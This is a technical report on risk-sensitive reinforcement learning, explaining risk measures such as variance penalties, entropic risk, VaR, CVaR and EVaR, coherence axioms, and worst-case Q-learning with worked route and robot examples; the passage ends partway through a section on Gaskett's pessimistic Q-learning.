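# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning: training agents for bad outcomes as well as average ones

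## Why training on average reward can leave an agent exposed to disaster

In reinforcement learning, a software agent makes a sequence of decisions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The usual aim is the highest average reward, which an agent can achieve even if it occasionally fails disastrously. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training agents to take into account how badly things can go as well as how well they go on average.

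### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, such as the possible positions of a car on a map; a set of actions; transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s; and a reward function R(s, a), which assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each step, the agent observes the state and picks an action using a rule called its policy. The environment then produces a reward and a new state. This repeats until the episode ends, for instance when the car arrives or crashes.

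The total reward from one episode is the return. Most methods discount it, multiplying later rewards by higher powers of a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting keeps the total finite when an episode could last forever, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

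The return is random because the transitions involve chance, so the same policy, from the same starting state, can collect a large total reward in one episode and incur a heavy loss in the next. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks policies only by their average return, which makes it risk-neutral.

### How an agent learns to maximise an average

Most learning methods rest on a value function, which assigns to each state the average return that follows from it under a given policy. If V(s) stands for the best average that any policy can achieve from state s, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

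V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. The sum over all next states s′ computes this average. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and there are few states, a computer can solve the equation directly. Usually the probabilities are unknown, so the agent has to learn from experience.

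Q-learning does this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the average return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes the action, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where η is a learning rate and the bracket is the gap between the fresh evidence and the old estimate. Murphy works through a row of three cells with a reward of 1 at the far end, taking γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode the move out of the third cell has the value 1. After the second episode the move from the second cell to the third has the value 0.9, and after the third episode the move out of the first cell has the value 0.81.

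When outcomes vary by chance, a small learning rate η makes the estimate settle close to their average. Suppose an action leads to a 40-point loss once in a hundred tries. This lowers the average by 0.4 points, the same as losing 0.4 points on every try, so the finished table of Q-values doesn't distinguish the two.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They represent it as a function with adjustable parameters, run some episodes, and shift the parameters in the direction that raises the average return. Estimates of that direction are noisy, so many versions, called actor-critic methods, also learn a value function to reduce the noise. Both policy-gradient methods and Q-learning can use a neural network instead of a table, which is what "deep" reinforcement learning means. A deep version of Q-learning became famous in 2015 for outperforming humans at various Atari games.

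### A shortcut with the better average

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a driving task. A car has to cross a grid to a target. It loses 1 point per step, gains 300 for arriving, and loses 40 if it crashes, which ends the drive. The direct route takes 91 steps and passes through twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. A detour avoids the hazards but takes 136 steps.

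The detour returns 300 − 136 = 164 points every time. The shortcut returns 209 points when it succeeds and 169.4 on average, including crashes. A risk-neutral agent therefore takes the shortcut, gaining 5.4 points on average but crashing in about 13.5% of its drives (1 − 0.988¹²). The figures imply that a drive with a crash ends at around −85 points. An agent that knew the probabilities and judged each route by its worst 10% of drives would take the detour, because the worst 10% on the shortcut are all crashes.

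Raising the crash penalty from 40 points to a little over 80 would give the detour the better average too. If 40 points fully reflected the harm of a crash, the shortcut would be a defensible choice. But designers can seldom assign a reliable number to a wrecked car or an injured passenger, and a small error in that number can switch a risk-neutral agent from one route to the other.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, point out that the risk-neutral approach ignores every feature of the distribution of outcomes except its mean. Their examples include stormwater systems that must not overflow and cancer treatments that must spare healthy cells. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, make the same criticism of reinforcement learning in health care, finance, robotics and autonomous driving, where a rare failure can do far more harm than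 a typical success does good.

### The 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning

Work on the problem began long before deep learning and used many different notions of risk. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, brought it together under one name. They define safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints", during learning, after deployment or both. The definition is loose, and many of the methods they go on to describe do not fit it well, since those methods maximise something other than the expected return. (Their "return" is itself an expectation, where most authors use the word for the random total.)

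García and Fernández divide the field into two branches. The first changes the optimisation criterion, which is the quantity the agent tries to maximise. The second keeps the criterion but changes exploration, which is how the agent tries out actions in order to learn. An agent in the second branch might start from a teacher's demonstrations, ask for help in unfamiliar states, or use a risk score to choose which actions to try. They acknowledge that the branches overlap, because an agent with a new criterion will also explore differently.

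Within the first branch they distinguish four kinds of criterion:

| Criterion | What the agent maximises | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The return in the worst case | The unluckiest outcome of chance; the worst of several possible models |
| Risk-sensitive | A balance of return and risk, set by a parameter | Exponential utility; average return minus a multiple of its variance, or of the probability of entering an error state |
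| Constrained | The average return, within limits | A ceiling on the variance; a floor under the average; being able to get back to the starting state |
| Other | Various, several of them from finance | Value at risk; the Sharpe ratio |

The following sections cover the first two kinds, worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria. They treat conditional value at risk (CVaR) as risk-sensitive, although García and Fernández placed it under "other". CVaR is the average return over a chosen fraction of outcomes, the worst ones. It fits the survey's own definition of a risk-sensitive criterion because that fraction is a parameter that controls the degree of caution. In 2015 CVaR was still marginal in reinforcement learning, and the CVaR algorithm that García and Fernández discuss had been shown to work only on an MDP with 14 states. Constrained methods had seen more practical use by then. For example,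 a tax-collection system at New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance learned under legal, business and resource constraints.

García and Fernández thought the worst-case methods they catalogued were overly pessimistic and the risk-sensitive ones could become so. They also reproduced an example by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki, in which an agent moves on a grid and slips in an unintended direction with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns 1 point, and entering an error state ends the episode with no reward. Every policy on this grid has the same worst outcome, so the worst-case criterion cannot rank them. Comparing variance doesn't help either, because a policy that heads straight for the error states has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals.

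García and Fernández conclude that neither measure suits every risky task. But the example illustrates a problem with the reward at least as much as with the measures. The reward includes no penalty for error states, so an agent that ends up in one earns the same as an agent that wanders without ever reaching a goal. A criterion based on returns can account for a disaster only to the extent that the rewards reflect it.

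### Chance, ignorance and trial and error

An agent can come to grief for three quite different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

García and Fernández use the term "inherent uncertainty" for chance in the environment, which better knowledge does not remove. A driver who knew the exact crash probability of every hazard cell would still crash on 13.5% of trips through the shortcut, and could avoid this only by choosing another route.

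An agent's estimated probabilities may also be wrong, because it has too little data, the data is noisy, or the world has changed since the data was collected. García and Fernández call this parameter uncertainty. Löhr and colleagues tested how the two interact by giving three agents a fixed set of observations of the map and varying the number of observations of each hazard cell from 1 to 400. Each agent planned a route from each of 30 randomly drawn datasets and drove it 1,000 times.

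The agent that maximised the average took the shortcut at every amount of data. A second agent used the same estimated crash probabilities but judged routes by CVaR, looking at the worst tenth of drives. It also took the shortcut at up to 67 observations per cell. At 90 observations it crossed the hazard in 73% of the datasets, and it became safe only from 167 onwards. It took the shortcut because a cell with no recorded crash gets an estimated crash probability of zero, so on a route made up of such cells even the worst tenth of the predicted drives contains no crash. The third agent also used CVaR but allowed for every crash probability that the data left plausible, and it took the detour from the first observation on.

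So caution about outcomes gave no protection when the estimates were too optimistic. The third agent, however, succeeded partly because of the set-up. Safe cells had 10,000 observations each, so the poorly known cells were also the dangerous ones. If an agent also knew little about the safe routes, the same avoidance of poorly known cells could easily make it choose a bad route or stop it from moving at all.

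Learning by trial and error is dangerous even if the final policy is excellent. A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-known action otherwise. García and Fernández warn that such rules may cause repeated crashes in a task such as hovering a helicopter. They add that an agent without outside knowledge has to enter an undesirable state before it can learn that the state is undesirable. Changing the optimization criterion does not remove this danger, because most methods that do so aim for a safe policy at the end of training. Many of them enter dangerous situations repeatedly until their estimates are good enough to avoid them.

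### Safe exploration in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems about accidents in machine-learning systems. One was safe exploration, or how an agent can learn about its surroundings without doing something harmful or irreversible. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

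Engineers often handle such cases with hand-written rules. For example, they might program a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues say this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. But they argue that nobody could list every possible catastrophe in advance for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, so a more general method is needed.

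"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six lines of research on safe exploration, starting with risk-sensitive performance criteria. These include optimising worst-case performance, keeping the probability of very bad performance small, and penalising variance. The paper refers readers to García and Fernández for a thorough review. Its grouping is slightly odd, because García and Fernández treated these methods as an alternative to changing exploration and noted that most of them do little for safety during learning.

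In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that risk-sensitive methods had not been tested with "expressive function approximators such as deep neural networks", though they expected some, including a modified policy gradient, to carry over. Researchers have since used such methods with deep networks. Jonnalagadda and colleagues cite one from 2020 for continuous control, *Mini-Batch Risk-Averse Deep Q-Learning* (2026) applies another to robot navigation, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single language model to work at several levels of caution.

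## Choosing a measure between the average and the worst case

A risk measure turns a distribution of returns into one number, which the agent maximises in place of the average. Measures between the average and the worst case differ in which bad outcomes they count and how heavily, so changing the measure can change the policy that the same agent learns in the same environment.

Three made-up routes will serve to compare them:

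| Route | Possible returns | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.99, −100 with probability 0.01 | 8.9 | 119.79 |
| B | 8 with probability 0.9, 4 with probability 0.1 | 7.6 | 1.44 |
| C | 5 for certain | 5 | 0 |

A risk-neutral agent takes Route A. An agent that considers only the worst case takes Route C, because C's lowest return is 5, compared with 4 for B and −100 for A. Each route is a single choice with a single random return. The section "Measuring risk over the whole episode or at every step" covers the further questions that arise when risk unfolds over many steps.

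### Average minus variance

The oldest of these measures subtracts a penalty for spread:

E[G] − λ Var(G)

Here Var(G) is the average squared distance of the return from its mean, and λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Harry Markowitz popularized this trade-off in the 1950s for choosing investments. With λ = 0.05, the three routes score 2.91, 7.53 and 5, so the agent takes Route B.

García and Fernández list several objections to variance as a measure of risk. It can understate rare but very severe events, and it penalises good surprises as much as bad ones. Wang and Chapman illustrate the second problem with flood control, where water well below its average level does little harm but adds to the variance just as a flood does. García and Fernández also note that optimising the variance criterion in an MDP is computationally hard in general, which the section "What caution costs in data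 and computation" discusses.

Penalizing unexpectedly good returns can lead to plainly unreasonable choices. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone describe two robot controllers facing four equally likely disturbances. Written as returns, the first controller gets −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the second gets −2, −2, −3 and −4. The first does better under one disturbance and equally well under the rest. But its returns are more spread out, so with λ = 1 it scores −3.75 against −3.44 for the second, and the robot picks the second.

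One fix is to penalize only shortfalls below the mean. The penalty becomes λ times the average of max(E[G] − G, 0), and for λ up to 1 the measure no longer makes this kind of mistake. It isn't necessarily very cautious, though. Even at λ = 1, the routes score 7.81, 7.24 and 5, so Route A ranks highest.

### Exponential utility

Economists often describe an attitude to risk with a utility function, which assigns a subjective worth to each outcome. The exponential utility −exp(−βg), with β > 0, makes each extra point worth less than the one before and makes large losses weigh very heavily. Averaging the utility and converting the result back into points gives the entropic risk:

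ERM_β(G) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)]

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the certain return that the agent would value as much as the gamble. Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied this idea to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). For processes of finite duration, they used value iteration, which solves a Bellman-type equation step by step. For processes that go on forever, they developed a policy-iteration method.

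Their agent has constant risk sensitivity, meaning that adding a fixed amount to every outcome leaves its preferences unchanged. It ranks the three routes the same way whether it has already collected 1,000 points or none, so it doesn't need to remember how much reward it has collected. Exponential utility is the only risk-sensitive utility with this property.

For small β, the entropic risk is close to the average minus a multiple of the variance:

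ERM_β(G) = E[G] − (β/2) Var(G) + terms in β² and higher powers

So β = 0.1 should roughly match λ = 0.05. It does for Route B, where the entropic risk is 7.52 and the approximation gives 7.53. For Route A, the entropic risk is −53.96 but the approximation gives 2.91. The difference comes from the 1% chance of a crash, which contributes 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220, to the average of exp(−0.1G), while the other 99% contributes about 0.36. The higher-order terms are negligible only when β times the spread of returns is small. Here the crash lies 110 points below the usual return, which gives 0.1 × 110 = 11.

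García and Fernández object that methods based on exponential utility equate risk with variance, and so fail when a low-variance policy carries a large risk. This objection is fair when β is small enough for the expansion to hold, but not in general, as Route A shows.

Their survey also contradicts itself about the sign of β. Its definition of risk-sensitive criteria associates β > 0 with risk aversion, but later on the same page, after the exponential formula, it associates β < 0 with risk aversion. The second statement is correct for the survey's formula, (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]. The formula given earlier in this report has the opposite sign in the exponent, so there a positive β means risk aversion. Anyone who copies a value of β from one paper into another's code should check the sign convention first, since the wrong sign produces an agent that seeks out risk.

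A more lasting difficulty is that β has no direct interpretation and depends on the units of reward. At β = 0.1 the agent takes Route B. At β = 2.5 the routes score −98.16, 4.92 and 5, so the agent takes Route C. Multiplying every reward by 25 while leaving β at 0.1 has the same effect on the choice as raising β to 2.5. An engineer who rescales the rewards to make training more stable therefore changes how cautious the agent is, unless they divide β by the same factor.

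### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) look at a chosen fraction α of the worst outcomes. VaR is the return at the border of that fraction:

VaR_α(G) = the smallest g for which P(G ≤ g) ≥ α

At α = 0.05, Route A has a VaR of 10. Only 1% of its returns are crashes, so the border of the worst 5% lies among the ordinary returns. Routes B and C have VaRs of 4 and 5, so the agent takes Route A. It would do the same if it lost a million points in a crash instead of a hundred. When α is lowered to 0.01, Route A's VaR drops from 10 to −100 at once, and the agent switches to Route C. The agent doesn't take Route B at any level.

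In *Expected Shortfall*, Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche explain the problem by comparing two questions about the worst cases of an investment. VaR answers the question of what the smallest loss in those cases is. It is more useful to know the expected loss in those cases, which is what CVaR measures. ("Expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR.) In terms of returns, CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels up to α:

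CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(G) du

The worst tenth of Route A's returns consists of all the crashes, which make up 1% of outcomes, and enough ordinary returns to supply the other 9%. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore (0.01 × (−100) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = −1. The choice of level matters a lot here:

| α | Route A | Route B | Route C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 5 | A |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 6 | 5 | B |
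| 0.1 | −1 | 4 | 5 | C |

Many descriptions define CVaR more simply, as the average of all returns at or below the VaR. This is correct for smooth distributions but can be badly wrong when a single return has a substantial probability. At α = 0.1, Route A's VaR is 10, and all its returns are at or below 10. The simple definition would therefore give it a CVaR of 8.9, its ordinary average, and the agent would take the route that the correct definition ranks last. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compare several such definitions and identify one that works properly for every distribution. The choice of definition matters when estimating CVaR from a finite set of episodes, because a sample always concentrates its probability on the returns observed.

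Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a second formula that is much easier to optimise. For returns it reads

CVaR_α(G) = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[max(c − G, 0)] }

The number c is a trial threshold. The formula starts from c and subtracts the average amount by which returns fall short of c, divided by α. For Route B at α = 0.2, a threshold of 7 gives 7 − 5 × 0.1 × 3 = 5.5, a threshold of 8 gives 8 − 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 6, and a threshold of 9 gives 2. The maximum is 6, as in the table, and the threshold that gives it, 8, is the VaR.

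This form doesn't require finding the VaR first. The expression in braces is concave in c, so any local maximum is also the global maximum. An average over sampled returns can replace the expectation, and a program can improve c and the decision together. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this form to choose investment portfolios by linear programming. They assumed smooth distributions for simplicity, and a later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to distributions with jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev count levels from the other end, so the levels they call common, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, correspond to α = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

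CVaR has a drawback too, since it ignores returns outside the tail. Suppose Route B's usual return rose from 8 to 80. At α = 0.1 its CVaR would still be 4, so the agent would still prefer a certain 5, even though Route B would return 80 nine times out of ten. A mixture of the average and CVaR avoids this. With equal weights, the original routes score 3.95, 5.8 and 5, and the improved Route B scores 38.2.

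### Entropic value at risk

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) combines exponential utility with a risk level. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it in 2011 and 2012, according to *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017). *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives it from the Chernoff inequality, a standard upper bound on the probability of extreme outcomes. For any return ℓ and any β > 0,

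P(G ≤ ℓ) ≤ E[exp(−βG)] exp(βℓ)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for ℓ gives ℓ = ERM_β(G) + (ln α)/β. The chance of a return at or below this ℓ is at most α. Each β gives a different guarantee, and EVaR is the best of them:

EVaR_α(G) = sup over β > 0 of { ERM_β(G) + (ln α)/β }

"Sup" means the maximum, or the limit the values approach if they have no maximum. *RASR* (2022) lists the main properties in terms of returns. EVaR is never higher than CVaR, which is never higher than VaR. At α = 1, EVaR equals the average, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst case.

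EVaR is practical to use because an algorithm can maximise it by solving exponential-utility problems for a range of β and keeping the best result. The designer chooses a level between 0 and 1 instead of choosing β directly, but the level doesn't mean what it means for CVaR. At α = 0.5, Routes A, B and C have EVaRs of −20.5, 5.7 and 5, so the agent takes Route B, whereas CVaR at the same level favours Route A. At α = 0.2, the EVaRs are −44.9, 4.5 and 5, so the agent takes Route C. EVaR is a lower bound on CVaR, but a loose one when a distribution contains a rare disaster, so the worst half of Route A's returns average well above −20.5.

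*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) prefers EVaR to CVaR partly because CVaR disregards outcomes outside the tail, whereas EVaR is "strictly monotone", meaning that an improvement in any outcome raises it. However, this doesn't hold if the worst outcome has a probability of α or more, because EVaR then equals the worst outcome. For Route B at α = 0.1, for example, EVaR would stay at 4, as CVaR would, even if the usual return rose from 8 to 80.

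### Coherent risk measures

With so many measures available, mathematicians have tried to state what any sensible one should satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for financial risk and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have all of them. In terms of returns they are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy returns at least as much as another whatever happens, it must not get a lower value.
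- Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount to every outcome raises the value by exactly that amount.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the value, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Subadditivity: the combined risk of two activities is no greater than the sum of their separate risks. For returns, the value of the total is at least the sum of the two values.

VaR fails the last one. If two robots each have an independent 4% chance of losing 100 points, each has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.05. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so together they have a VaR of −100. An operator who checked each robot's VaR separately would see no risk. CVaR is −80 for each robot and −103.2 for the pair, which is better than the sum of the separate values, −160.

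| Measure | Coherent? | Properties it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average; worst case | Yes | None |
| CVaR; EVaR | Yes | None |
| VaR | No | Subadditivity |
| Entropic risk | No | Positive homogeneity, subadditivity |
| Average minus variance | No | Monotonicity, positive homogeneity, subadditivity |

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches the same conclusions about VaR, CVaR, EVaR and entropic risk. Majumdar and Pavone's table also lists the mean-variance measure as not translation invariant, but this appears to be a mistake, because adding a constant to every return shifts the mean by that constant and leaves the variance unchanged.

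### Should robots have to satisfy the axioms?

Majumdar and Pavone argue that roboticists should insist on such properties. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot may cause. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of the robot's risk. Demanding a larger deposit for a robot that costs less in every circumstance would be absurd, which is the argument for monotonicity. If a robot will also incur a fixed fee, its deposit should rise by that fee. Changing the currency should change only the units of the deposit. Running two robots should require a deposit no larger than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly.

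They add two further axioms. If two costs always rise and fall together, combining them doesn't reduce the risk, so their deposits should add up. And two robots with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit, even if different circumstances cause those costs. The measures that satisfy all six axioms are exactly the weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels. The equal mixture of average and CVaR used above is one of them, since the average is CVaR at α = 1. None of these measures can value a policy above its average return, so none could give Route A the value of 10 that VaR gives it.

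The argument also has a precedent in banking. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk. Majumdar and Pavone expect that regulators may one day approve official risk measures for autonomous cars and drones in a similar way. The usual alternative is to adjust the costs by hand until the robot behaves cautiously. They call this "cost function hacking" and argue that it can easily make the robot behave irrationally.

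However, the axioms leave open the most important decision, which is which measure to use. The plain average and the worst case both satisfy all six. So does CVaR at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, although the agent takes a different route at each of these levels. We could therefore learn little about how often a robot crashes from knowing that its risk measure meets the axioms. Majumdar and Pavone recognise that someone still has to choose a measure from the class, and suggest learning one from how people judge risks in the application.

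Positive homogeneity is the easiest axiom to dispute. The argument for it treats a larger cost as the same cost in smaller units, but an accident ten times as large is more than a change of units. A company that could absorb a loss of $10,000 might reasonably pay far more than a hundred times as much to avoid a loss of $1 million that would bankrupt it. Entropic risk can express that attitude, which is why it fails the axiom. The argument also assumes that all costs are in money, which is a strong assumption in reinforcement learning, where designers often choose rewards for convenience in training.

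Whether subadditivity is a reasonable requirement depends on the two activities. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that it makes sense for low-level control. They describe a humanoid robot that receives one penalty for tilting its torso and another for looking away from its target. It cannot do one task without the other, so there are no separate risks to compare. Some economists reject the axiom even for banks, arguing that after a merger one part's losses can bring down the other. Similarly, if two delivery robots collide in a corridor, their joint penalty is no longer the sum of the penalties each would have received alone. A reader could easily mistake the axiom for a claim that such arrangements are safe.

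I think Majumdar and Pavone's case is strongest for monotonicity.

A measure that isn't monotonic can make an agent give up reward for no benefit, as in the example of the two controllers, and no attitude to risk justifies that. Of the measures compared here, only the average minus variance isn't monotonic.

### How the measure and the level change the route

Each measure has switching points, at which the agent changes from one route to another:

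| Measure | Takes Route A | Takes Route B | Takes Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minus λ × variance | λ below 0.011 | λ from 0.011 to 1.8 | λ above 1.8 |
| Entropic risk | β below 0.013 | β from 0.013 to 2.3 | β above 2.3 |
| VaR | α above 0.01 | Never | α of 0.01 or less |
| CVaR | α above 0.35 | α from 0.13 to 0.35 | α below 0.13 |
| EVaR | α above about 0.99 | α from 0.30 to 0.99 | α below 0.30 |

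Every measure except VaR can lead the agent to choose any of the three routes, so the setting matters as much as the formula. A level chosen for one measure also doesn't carry over to another. A designer who replaces CVaR with EVaR and keeps α = 0.2 moves the agent from Route B to Route C, which lowers its average return by 2.6 points.

The differences would be much smaller if returns were normally distributed. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that when losses are normally distributed and investors must accept the minimum permitted average return to reduce their risk, the portfolio with the smallest variance also has the best VaR and CVaR for any α up to 0.5. For a normal distribution at α = 0.05, VaR, CVaR and EVaR lie about 1.64, 2.06 and 2.45 standard deviations below the mean. But people usually want a risk measure because of rare disasters, which make the distribution far from normal.

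Wang and Chapman conclude that the right measure depends on the application. For a self-driving car on an ordinary trip, they think it may be appropriate to penalise the variance of its distance from the planned path. In a collision, the passengers' peak acceleration matters more. VaR can be adequate when the harm is all-or-nothing, such as touching an obstacle, because it then reflects the probability of the event and severity does not vary. Exponential utility was the usual choice for autonomous systems until the early 2000s and remains popular, largely because it is easier to optimise over many steps. CVaR has become more popular since then. It is coherent, it accounts for the size of a disaster, and a designer can explain α to someone outside the field as the share of cases, starting from the worst, that the measure counts.

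These comparisons assume that the probabilities are right. If Route A's chance of a crash were 2% instead of 1%, its average return would fall to 7.8, and a risk-neutral agent would still take it. But its CVaR at α = 0.5 would fall from 7.8 to 5.6, so an agent using that measure would switch to Route B. Coherent risk measures are closely connected mathematically to errors of this kind (see "Guarding against a wrong model of the world").

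## Optimising the worst possible outcome

The worst-case criterion ranks policies by the lowest return each can produce. It has no parameter to set and uses no probabilities, so an agent can learn to satisfy it with a very simple algorithm. The drawback is that it gives full weight to a possible disaster, however unlikely.

### The max-min objective

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. If Ω(π) is the set of trajectories that can occur under policy π, and G(w) is the return of trajectory w, the objective is

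max over π of min over w in Ω(π) of G(w)

The inner minimum finds each policy's worst trajectory, and the outer maximum picks the policy whose worst trajectory is best. Ω(π) includes even trajectories with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this criterion at a time when most researchers in the field were paying no attention to risk. The paper works with costs and minimises the largest possible total, which comes to the same thing. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, give the matching Bellman equation. If the reward may depend on the next state as well, it reads

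V(s) = max over a of min over s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The ordinary Bellman equation weights each next state by its probability, whereas the worst-case version only takes into account whether that probability is above zero. The worst-case equation also describes a game in which an opponent sees the agent's action and then picks the next state from the possible ones.

### Heger's algorithm, step by step

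Heger's counterpart of Q-learning, called Q̂-learning, uses the same experience but a different update:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

It keeps the old estimate or the newly observed value, whichever is lower.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a door by an icy path, which costs 1 point, or a gravel path, which costs 3. Handing over the parcel at the door earns 10 points. On the ice the robot has a 1% chance of slipping, which costs 100 points and ends the episode. Let γ = 0.9, start every estimate at 20, and let the robot always take the path with the higher estimate, beginning with the ice:

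| What happens | Newly observed value | Ice | Gravel | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Crosses the ice safely | −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Hands over the parcel | 10 | 17 | 20 | 10 |
| Takes the gravel | −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 | 17 | 6 | 10 |
| Crosses the ice safely | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Slips on the ice | −100 | −100 | 6 | 10 |

After the fourth update the robot keeps choosing the ice, because 8 is more than 6, until it slips. From then on it takes the gravel. If it tried the ice again and crossed safely, the new value would be 8, but the estimate would stay at −100. Ordinary Q-learning with a small learning rate would settle near 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.92 for the ice and keep choosing it.

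Each estimate can only fall or stay the same, since the minimum of two numbers is never greater than either. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describes the algorithm as a memory of the worst sample so far and notes that it needs no learning rate. It also doesn't need probabilities, because one slip lowers the estimate to −100 whether slips happen once in ten crossings or once in ten thousand.

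The estimates must start optimistic because one that starts too low can never rise to the true value. If the robot's estimate for the gravel had started at −200, it would have stayed there, and the robot would have preferred the ice even after slipping. Littman and Szepesvári require an initial value above the true one for every state and action.

### What the final values guarantee

Once the estimates have reached their true values, an agent that follows them is guaranteed a minimum return, which is 6 points for the robot on the gravel path. This holds if the agent has tried every action in every state often enough to see every possible result, the environment does not change, and the agent stores its estimates in a table. Heger (1996) points out in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* that convergence to the optimal values "is no longer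 guaranteed" when neural networks replace tables.

Q̂ is too high until the end of learning, when it becomes what García and Fernández describe as essentially a lower bound on value. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for a related method that takes the minimum over all next states observed so far. With more episodes, that method's estimates fall towards the true worst-case value or stay the same. Before the delivery robot first slipped, its estimate for the ice was 8, although the true worst case was −100.

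Nothing in the table shows whether this process has finished. About 5% of such robots would cross the ice 300 times without slipping, and their estimates would look just as settled as those of a robot on a path with no ice. Like most methods that change the criterion, Q̂-learning also gives no protection during training. (The section "What caution costs in data and computation" covers how much experience worst-case learning takes.)

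### One point of average return for 266 in the worst case

Heger illustrated the criterion with a small decision problem, which García and Fernández reproduce:

| Policy | Average return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

A risk-neutral agent chooses π because its average return is one point higher. An agent using the worst-case criterion chooses μ, because its worst return is 266 points higher. Most people would probably choose μ too.

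Heger's example shows that the average can be a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the minimum is a good one, because its numbers favour the worst-case criterion. The criterion compares only the worst outcomes, so it would still pick μ if π averaged 3,110 + 2γ, or if π's bad outcome happened once in a million episodes.

### Gaskett's cliff

In 2003 Chris Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in a cliff world, a grid on which an agent has to walk to a goal without falling off an edge. In his version, the agent's movement was partly random. *Risk-Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Law, 2005) reports that when the agent always took the action with the highest estimate, it learned to jump off the cliff from the starting square.

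When no route is entirely safe, the worst-case criterion recommends jumping at once. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, with no discounting. Jumping at once returns −100, while setting out and falling after five steps returns −105. If a fall is possible on every route, the worst case never includes reaching the goal, so the agent can improve it only by taking fewer steps. With a discount factor below 0.99, the agent would instead delay the fall for as long as possible, which is no more useful.

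When the agent instead took occasional random actions, the same algorithm that had produced suicidal behaviour learned a reckless path very close to the edge. This is probably because, if a fall is possible everywhere, the criterion does not favour walking where falls are rarer. Gaskett concluded that this kind of pessimism suits only games against an adversary.

### A compromise between optimism and pessimism

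Gaskett proposed β-pessimistic Q-learning instead. Its β is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the β of entropic risk:

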